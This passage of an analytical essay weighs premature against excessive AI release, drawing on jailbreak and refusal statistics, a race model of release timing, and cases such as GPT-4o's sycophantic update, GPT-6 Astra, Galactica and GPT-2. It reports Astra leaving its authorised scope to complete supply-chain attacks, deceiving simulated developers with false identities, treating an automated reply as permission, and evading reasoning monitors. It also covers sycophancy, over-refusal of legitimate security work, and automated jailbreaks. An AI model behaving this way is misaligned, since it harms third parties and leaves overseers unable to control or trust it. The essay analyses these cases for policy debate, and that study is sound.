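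But most organisations are not fully hardened, and Irregular judged that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The premise about serious harm is therefore strong for these models, though it would be weak for a model that mainly writes letters and summarises meetings.

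Unlike customers, the owners of computers that an attacker or a stray agent breaks into have not agreed to the developer's terms of use. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

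Consent cannot be an absolute requirement. Pedestrians never agreed to cars, and giving every affected person a veto would block almost any technology, including AI tools that help hospitals repair their software. But the lack of consent still affects who may decide that a risk is worth taking. A customer can accept a risk to himself for the sake of a useful product, but neither he nor the company selling it can accept that risk on behalf of a hospital.

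Making developers pay for damage would correct some of this. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that developers' civil and criminal liability would be "incredible". But a victim has to trace an attack to a particular model, and a developer may not have enough money to cover a very large loss.

### Harm that outlasts the model

Withdrawing a hosted model cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as the theft of files or a patient's death while a hospital's computers were down, and it may come too late to prevent further harm. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to see that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was faulty, and about another day to remove it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than sixteen hours to take over AISI's simulated network. When harm can happen this fast, withdrawing a model is a poor substitute for monitoring that can stop an agent mid-task.

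Many harms develop more slowly or are easier to repair, such as faulty code that a programmer catches the next day. When these are the main risks, it can be reasonable to release a hosted model and fix it later.

### Whether the safeguards are adequate

By December 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Safeguards had improved over successive models, and its testers now needed several hours rather than minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. Two months later AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

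OpenAI's figures for Astra can be read in a similar way. On the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would probably succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and the product has classifiers and account checks in addition to the model's own refusals, so this calculation does not estimate how often attackers succeed. It does show that a high refusal rate alone does not establish that a model is safe.

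Supporters of faster release rightly object that there is no agreed measure of "adequate". OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" without saying what level of risk would have been too high. Two days before the launch, it was still working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. In October 2026, AISI was still setting out how it would work with industry to develop best practice. Without an agreed measure, critics can call any safeguards inadequate.

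The lack of a measure is equally a problem for a developer that wants to show its safeguards are adequate. A standard can be useful before the whole industry accepts it. Before testing, a developer could write down which results would stop the release, such as outside experts finding a jailbreak in under a certain number of hours or agents taking unauthorised actions above a certain rate. An independent body could then check the results. Critics who accepted the thresholds in advance could not easily demand more afterwards. The thresholds would need to become stricter as models improve, because a jailbreak matters much more in a model that can break into a company's computer systems.

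### What waiting can achieve

OpenAI's delays are mixed evidence that waiting helps. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed, refused far more harmful requests than its predecessor, but some of that gain came from new training methods that OpenAI might have used anyway. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, Bloomberg reports, the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Yet GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released instead, was at first easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so time spent repairing one weakness does not necessarily help with another.

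Safeguards and delays also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including in some work not directly related to security. While a model is held back, its developer misses what it would learn from real use, users go without the model, and rivals catch up. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Given that gap, a six-week delay to fix a known fault is fairly easy to defend, but a year's delay is much harder to defend unless rivals wait too.

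### Why competition can bring releases forward

Rivals often will not wait, so each company has a reason to release earlier than it would like. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes this as a preemption game, in which each player gains by moving just before the other. The paper is an unreviewed preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete".

Two firms start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses only its release date, t. A firm that releases at t earns:

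Profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

Here q(t) is the model's quality, which rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The value of that quality to customers is v, and e^(−rt) discounts later profits at a rate r, because a firm prefers money now. The firm's market share is s. The firm that releases first gets a share α of more than half, because customers build their work around its product and find it hard to switch. The other firm gets 1 − α, and firms that release together get half each.

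Suppose both firms plan to release on the date that a firm without rivals would choose. Either could release slightly earlier, lose almost no quality, and get the larger share of the market. The other firm can see this and would release earlier still. They stop moving their dates forward when going first with a poor model earns no more than waiting and taking the smaller share with a good one.

Neither firm counts the harm to outsiders, h, which Qi assumes falls as quality rises. A planner acting for society would count it, and would choose the date with the highest value of:

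e^(−rt) × [½ × v(q(t)) − λ × h(q(t))]

where λ is the weight given to harm. Qi works through an example with α = 0.7, r = 0.1, λ = 1, quality equal to 1 − e^(−t), value equal to quality, and harm equal to (1 − quality)². The dates come from Qi, and the other two columns follow from the formulas. The units of time do not correspond to months or years.

| Who chooses the date | Release date | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Harm |
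|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 0.38 | 32% | 0.46 |
| One firm without rivals | 2.40 | 91% | 0.008 |
| A planner acting for society | 2.64 | 93% | 0.005 |

The race causes nearly all of the premature release. A firm without rivals releases at 2.40, close to the best date, even though it ignores harm completely, because customers will pay more for a better model. The race also lowers the firms' own earnings. Each would earn about 0.36 if both could commit to waiting until 2.40, but a firm that goes first at 0.38 earns only 0.21.

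These numbers imply that one firm should release early and the other should wait, whereas Qi says that both release at 0.38. If both did, they would share the market and earn only 0.15 each, while a firm that waited until 2.40 and took the remaining 30% would earn 0.21. The first release is still premature.

The result depends heavily on the advantage of being first. Qi assumes that the first firm keeps 70% of the market however poor its model is, which would not hold if customers could switch easily. But even a small lasting advantage matters. With a share of 55%, the same formula gives a first release time of about 1.05, still less than half the time a firm without rivals would take.

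Qi's assumption that a better model is safer is more doubtful. It is plausible for faults such as false answers, which more development tends to reduce. For cyberattacks the reverse may be true, since further training can make a model more dangerous, and delaying release makes it safer only if the developer uses the time to work on safeguards. In the basic model, Qi also assumes that quality improves predictably, that firms learn nothing from releasing, and that they bear none of the harm, though real companies bear some of it through lawsuits and lost trust.

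In the example, the best remedy is a minimum standard that every model must meet before release, because neither firm can gain by releasing a worse one. A binding promise by both firms to wait until 2.40 works almost as well. A tax equal to the harm delays the release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because the reward for being first remains.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period, in which a regulator freezes a model during its review, would lead firms to submit worse models sooner. The printed proof does not support this. The waiting period reduces both firms' profits by the same factor, which cancels out, so the firms would submit at 0.38 with the same quality as before and release later. Freezing a model may still waste time that its developer could have spent improving it, but the claim that this lowers quality needs a different proof.

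Evidence from the industry fits the idea of a race, though not conclusively. In CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, industry experts said in 2025 that companies were taking more and more shortcuts in safety testing. Qi points to Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures fell behind, and whose chief scientist said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during a fierce contest with Anthropic, so companies sometimes hold back even when waiting puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

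### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health.

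The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's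 biggest mistake in the episode was trusting its metrics over its testers (Willison, 2025).

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the update was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

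The GPT-4o update was a fairly clear case of premature release. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so they would have lost little by waiting a few more weeks for the update, and a test for sycophancy could have caught the fault. Users also could not have accepted the risk, because OpenAI had not announced the change in advance. The harm is harder to assess, since OpenAI gave no count of people who acted on the model's bad advice.

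The case gives less support to the claim about competition. In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision to favourable test results and doesn't mention a rival. It also doesn't say how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this happened often, a rule that stopped a launch for every such doubt would cause many pointless delays. A better rule would be to investigate the doubt before launching, which in this case might have meant writing one more test.

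### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because OpenAI anticipated the danger and delayed. On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for dangerous actions.

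OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests by experts, Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

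The staged release began two days later with organisations in the Daybreak programme. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. If the blocks worked, most customers therefore received a powerful general model without its most dangerous uses.

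On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed a reason to doubt its monitoring. Its monitors read the reasoning that the model writes down as it works, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that it had seen evasion mostly when the model was instructed to do it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in every setting.

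On 28 September AISI published results from its own tests of a pre-release version of Astra. AISI had given the model a security task in a simulated environment and told it which systems were in scope. In 29.2% of runs Astra went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented false identities to deceive simulated software developers. It often asked permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

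OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend, and Astra never exceeded its scope in the company's own test of overstepping. A model can do well on such a test and still misbehave elsewhere, because it may behave well only in situations that resemble its training. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar case from OpenAI's simulation of coding work, in which Astra showed about half as much of the most serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol but about as much minor misbehaviour. The paper argues that OpenAI had trained away particular faults without fixing their cause. That is possible, but serious faults may instead be easier for a model to learn to avoid.

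### What tests with the safeguards off can show

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the 29.2% describes the model without an important part of its protection. It is not the share of customers' tasks that end in an attack, because most customers never give Astra a security task, and those who do face the classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring. If these safeguards stopped 99% of such attempts, about 0.3% of runs like AISI's would end in a completed attack. The 99% is only an illustration, and a model that can sometimes evade monitors might get more than 1% of its attempts through.

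The rate also depends on the details of the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites a lower figure from AISI, up to 12%, for runs in which the instructions left it unclear whether the internet was in scope. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, so it might have been more careful in real ones. Transformer notes AISI's response that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

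Testing without safeguards is still worthwhile. It shows what could happen if a jailbreak defeats the classifiers, someone steals the weights, or the company uses the model internally with weaker protection. It also allows a fair comparison between models, and the newer model was considerably worse. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that Astra needs strong external controls and that the company should not rely on the model's own restraint.

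The December test of the simulated company network has the same limits. OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Haigh also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team.

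To learn whether Astra's safeguards are adequate, outsiders would have to test the finished product with everything switched on, and give skilled attackers enough time to look for a way past them. Even such tests can mislead. AISI reported in November 2026 that the choice of attack strategy in a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. Records of real use would help settle the question. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools outside the company, so it is in the best position to count how often the model oversteps its limits, how often the safeguards stop it, and how often they interrupt legitimate work.

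## The argument that excessive control does harm

Critics of restriction make five claims. They argue that holding a system back loses or delays useful work, that the people with no other source of help lose the most, that wide use reveals faults that testing misses, that restricted access concentrates knowledge and power in a few companies and governments, and that the feared harm is overstated. Any one of these claims could justify an earlier release if it were strong enough, whereas the argument for waiting needs all of its premises to be true. Many people accept only some of the claims. For example, someone can think AI is very dangerous and still oppose restriction because leaving it to a handful of companies seems more dangerous.

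### Work that is lost or delayed

In the Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, lists benefits he expects from wide access to advanced AI, including treatments for rare diseases, tutoring for students whose parents cannot pay for it, and businesses that one person can start. He does not estimate how much of this people would lose if release were delayed.

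The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits lost when a policy restricts access to AI. If they are right, neither a company that delays a release nor its critics can show whether the lost benefits were large or small.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials had badly underestimated its ordinary uses. They could be making the same mistake about AI, though one well-remembered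 case doesn't show how often restrictions turn out to be mistaken.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations have to build products and change how people work. This suggests an objection to their own argument. If a hospital needs two years to adopt a new system, receiving the model six weeks late may do it little harm. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through this process. The harms may therefore arrive before the benefits, which favours a short delay.

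A supporter of release could reply that the hospital cannot start adapting until it has the model, so a late release delays everything that follows. This is a good reply when the model can do something new, but it is weaker when the hospital could start with last year's version and switch later.

### When a filter blocks the wrong people

Controls can also block useful work after a system is released. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious requests it lets through. With a given classifier, a developer can usually lower one rate only by raising the other.

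Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is malicious.

| Setting | False positive rate | False negative rate | Malicious requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 5% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 3% | 1% | 10 | 29,970 |

Even the lenient setting blocks about ten legitimate requests for every malicious one, because nearly all requests are legitimate. The strict setting stops 40 more malicious requests but blocks 19,980 more legitimate ones, or about 500 for each additional malicious request stopped. If a wrongful block wastes ten minutes, 500 of them waste about 83 hours of work. Stopping a serious step towards a biological weapon easily justifies that loss, but stopping one spam email does not.

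As with medicines, a single threshold for every subject is a poor policy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each kind of security request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A fifth property, technical complexity, affects both the harm and the benefit. A developer using this scheme might train a model to refuse to write a complete attack tool but to explain a flaw that has been fixed.

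Some of the best evidence on wrongful refusal comes from a student competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (making it more difficult to attack) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

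The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, but 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the first set of requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

These rates probably overstate the problem in current products, because all three models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague or unhelpful answers as refusals. The study also included no malicious requests for comparison, so it can't show whether a model that refused less would have helped more attackers. It does show that the refusal rate can be very high in the work where a refusal matters most, even when the average is much lower.

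The same problem affects figures for biology. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But most customers never ask about biology. If 1% of requests concerned it and all the additional refusals fell on those requests, the classifiers would be blocking 38% of them. Outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards hinder biologists unless the developer publishes the refusal rate for biologists.

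Giving every scientist access would not solve this. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Wrongful blocks disrupt agents more than chatbots. If a classifier checks every step an agent takes and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate steps, it will interrupt about 63% of legitimate 100-step tasks, assuming the errors are independent. A chatbot user can rephrase a blocked request, but a blocked agent may stop halfway through a repair. Training an agent to be careful can have a similar effect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

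Better classifiers can reduce both wrongful blocks and jailbreaks, as Anthropic says its filters for Fable 5.2 did. Until they do, developers should measure wrongful blocks as carefully as jailbreaks.

### Who loses most from a restriction

When a model refuses to help, a large bank can ask its own security staff and has a good chance of getting into a programme for vetted customers. A village school has neither option. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with the weakest defences. But criminals can pick a model that doesn't refuse, or retrain an open one until it stops refusing.

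Zuckerberg similarly argues that a free AI system adds more to the lives of ordinary people without tutors, lawyers or good doctors than to those of wealthy families, who already have them. He says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people.

This claim is plausible, but neither essay measures who loses when a company delays or restricts a model. The people who would gain most from access are often the least protected from the model's faults. Someone with no doctor gains most from a chatbot's medical advice but has nobody to correct it. A school without security staff may be unable to act on a list of flaws in its software, while an attacker can use the list immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that protecting such places takes money and planning. The claim is strongest for models with mild risks, where unrestricted access does little harm to outsiders. If a model can break into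 computer systems, releasing it without giving the school practical help could leave the school worse off.

### What wide use can teach

OpenAI has long defended gradual deployment as a way of learning. In a comment on open weights to an American government agency, it argued that laboratory tests cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model (OpenAI (2024)). It concluded that a developer should release increasingly capable systems in steps, watch what happens, and use what it learns to make the next one safer.

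OpenAI cited its work with Microsoft against hackers linked to governments, who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to support their attacks. The companies could detect and disrupt these operations because the models ran on computers they controlled. OpenAI said that it could not have stopped the hackers if they had obtained the models' weights, so the argument supports hosted release.

Gradual deployment also came with conditions. In 2024 OpenAI said it would not deploy models it rated "High" or "Critical", and would not train "Critical" ones, unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". In September 2026 it nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, and two more with the same rating followed in November. OpenAI has since revised its rating system, so the labels may not mean the same thing, but gradual deployment now covers systems it once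 would have excluded or treated as exceptional.

The number of users a developer needs to find a fault depends on how rare the fault is. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the developer must observe about 30,000 tasks. A preview with a thousand users could supply that many if each user ran thirty. For the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks, the developer must observe about 30 million, which only a wide release is likely to supply. In both cases, someone must also recognise the fault when it happens.

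The argument from learning often supports a longer preview better than an immediate public launch. Wide use of the GPT-4o update exposed the model's flattery within days, but a simple test could have done so without involving the public. Some faults are too rare for a preview to reveal, but they are a reason for wide release only if society can bear the first few failures.

Advocates of open research want outsiders to examine the model itself, as well as its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when only a few companies have the expertise to build advanced models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. OpenAI agreed in its 2024 comment that published weights help academics study how models work.

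Publishing a model's weights lets many more people investigate it, but its developer can no longer see how people misuse it. Some researchers could instead work with special access to a hosted model, provided that the company doesn't reserve that access for people likely to reach flattering conclusions.

### Power in a few hands

Zuckerberg argues that the most dangerous outcome would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he reasons, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where a single owner of a vastly superior AI system could break into almost anything, but general access would let people repair their systems.

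This is a serious objection to keeping a model completely closed, because the company still has the model when the public doesn't. But giving people access doesn't necessarily give them control. Billions of customers of a hosted Meta assistant would still depend on Meta, which could change or withdraw it. Zuckerberg also wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect important systems early. That may be sensible, but it gives the state a head start over everyone else.

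The comparison with lawyers also assumes that two equally strong sides cancel each other out. That may be true in court, and perhaps in cybersecurity, but the assumption works badly for disease, because someone who designs a pathogen can act long before anyone has produced and distributed a vaccine. Zuckerberg is more cautious about disease. He asks for "additional humility", wants tighter control of dangerous materials, and would change course if harmful examples began to appear, but the first example could be an epidemic.

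Meta also has a commercial interest in the argument. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that the company had spent about a year concentrating on proprietary models it could charge for. On the day Zuckerberg's essay came out, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would publish weights for a version of the more powerful Muse Spark. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, thinks wide distribution is no answer. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment", and called for governments to pause advanced AI while people continue to benefit from tools they can control.

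### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentration for a different reason. They think attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI are fragile, and call them "nonproliferation", a word borrowed from nuclear weapons policy. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI models are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. A policy that relies on keeping a capability rare fails as soon as someone steals the weights or builds a comparable model. If most businesses depend on the same few models, a single flaw can also affect all of those businesses, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

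Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who report flaws, repairing software faster, and testing the defences of hospitals and schools as well as technology firms. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether an attacker uses a restricted model, an open one or none.

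Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in many unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. When computer viruses first spread over the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites.

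The main weakness of the resilience view is that it depends on somebody building the resilience, and the authors themselves say the American government has done little. They also grant that restricting the most advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run", though open-weight models are only months behind. A few months could be enough to repair the most important software, in which case restriction would support resilience by allowing time for the repairs.

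Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments find it easier to burden AI companies than to repair thousands of public systems, so a restriction may become an excuse for neglecting the repairs. That is a good reason to attach a list of repairs and a deadline to any restriction, but not to release a dangerous model before the repairs have begun. They themselves recommend being cautious about open releases and ready to change course, because such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

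### Whether the feared harm is overstated

In July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called predictions that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). He had argued earlier that pessimism discourages the investment that would make AI safer (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). By September he put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the mood around AI "a panic" made worse by an election season (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

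A prediction about the end of the world has little bearing on most release decisions, because a model that won't destroy humanity may still help someone shut down a hospital's computers. Huang also suggests that concern about cybersecurity is a way to sell products. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him telling investors that the industry was about to launch products, and asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Some of the most worrying test results come from AISI, which has no such products to sell, though security companies certainly do profit from fear.

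Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument for doubt. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of how one would happen. Estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a “0% chance”* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This objection applies to both his estimate and Huang's 0%.

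Each side also accuses the other of bad motives. Huang said that AI leaders who urge a slowdown must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His company sells chips to the leading AI developers, and Sacks is a venture capitalist with many technology investments. All of these people stand to gain from the policy they recommend, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them.

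The case against restriction doesn't depend on this fifth claim. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that AI is so powerful that Western countries must not slow their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks.

### Slowing down without stopping

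Several of these critics accept that a developer should sometimes wait. Weeks before he put the risk at zero, Huang said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also says companies should not release products before they are ready. Sacks told AI companies, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, yet Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

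Many people who want a slowdown don't want a halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and to give outside evaluators extensive access to its systems. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that Sacks contrasted Amodei's position with Senator Bernie Sanders' demand to "shut it all down", and told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow themselves down. He objected to their also asking for regulation, which he suspected was an attempt to protect their position.

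Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies will wait without being forced to. Zuckerberg thinks they will, because customers avoid agents that ignore instructions and courts can make companies pay for damage. The risk of losing customers works well as an incentive when the customer is the one harmed. It does much less to protect a stranger whose computers are attacked by an agent following a customer's orders, and neither incentive removes the reward for releasing first.

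### Google and LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try a few limited demonstrations through an app. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days. In December Google's leaders told staff that a mistake by a chatbot could do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. In March 2023 Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain. Bard at first ran on a version of LaMDA.

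Supporters of restraint can say that Google was right that language models invented facts, and that people expect Google to give correct answers. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Chatbots also posed dangers beyond wrong answers. Two engineers who had worked on LaMDA left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 a mother sued the company over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its characters.

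Critics of restraint can answer that millions of people found ChatGPT useful despite its errors, and that Google's caution kept the technology from the public only until a rival released its own. That caution also led some of the people who knew the model best to leave Google.

ChatGPT's success doesn't prove that LaMDA was ready in 2021, since the two models were trained differently. Google's stated worry was also largely about its own reputation, and protecting that doesn't make anyone else safer. A cautious first year seems defensible. By the autumn of 2022, a wider hosted trial with clear warnings would probably have taught Google more than its small demonstrations did, at modest risk.

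### Meta and Galactica

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta presented it as a tool that could summarise research, solve problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got it to produce false articles in a convincing scientific style, including a history of bears in space, and some of its references were invented. Meta withdrew the public demo on the third day.

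One reading is that the release was premature. Meta knew that language models invent things and warned users about it, but still offered this one for work where accuracy matters most. Scientists feared that fake papers would become easier to write and harder to detect. The public would have lost very little if Meta had spent a few more weeks checking references or making its claims more modest.

The withdrawal can also be read as excessive. Critics had shown that the model could produce nonsense, but nobody had established that the demonstration caused serious harm in its three days online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake and stayed online, and its users gradually learned to check what it told them.

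Withdrawing the demonstration did little to prevent deliberate misuse, because Meta left the weights available for download. Anyone with the skill to run the model could still produce fake papers, while curious scientists without that skill lost access. Rather than close the page or leave it as it was, Meta would have done better to relaunch the demonstration as an experiment, with its errors displayed prominently, and find out whether researchers still had a use for it.

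## Releasing weights that cannot be recalled

Meta could close Galactica's web page, but it could not recall copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. OpenAI had faced the same problem three years earlier with its language model GPT-2. Both sides still cite that case because OpenAI withheld the model for fear of misuse, then published it, and no large-scale misuse came to light.

### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

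OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build a copy, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

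In February OpenAI gave no date for releasing the rest. It adopted staged release only in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. Synced (2019) reported that the final release came on 5 November, 264 days after the February announcement.

| Released in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of full size | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
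| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model like this one |
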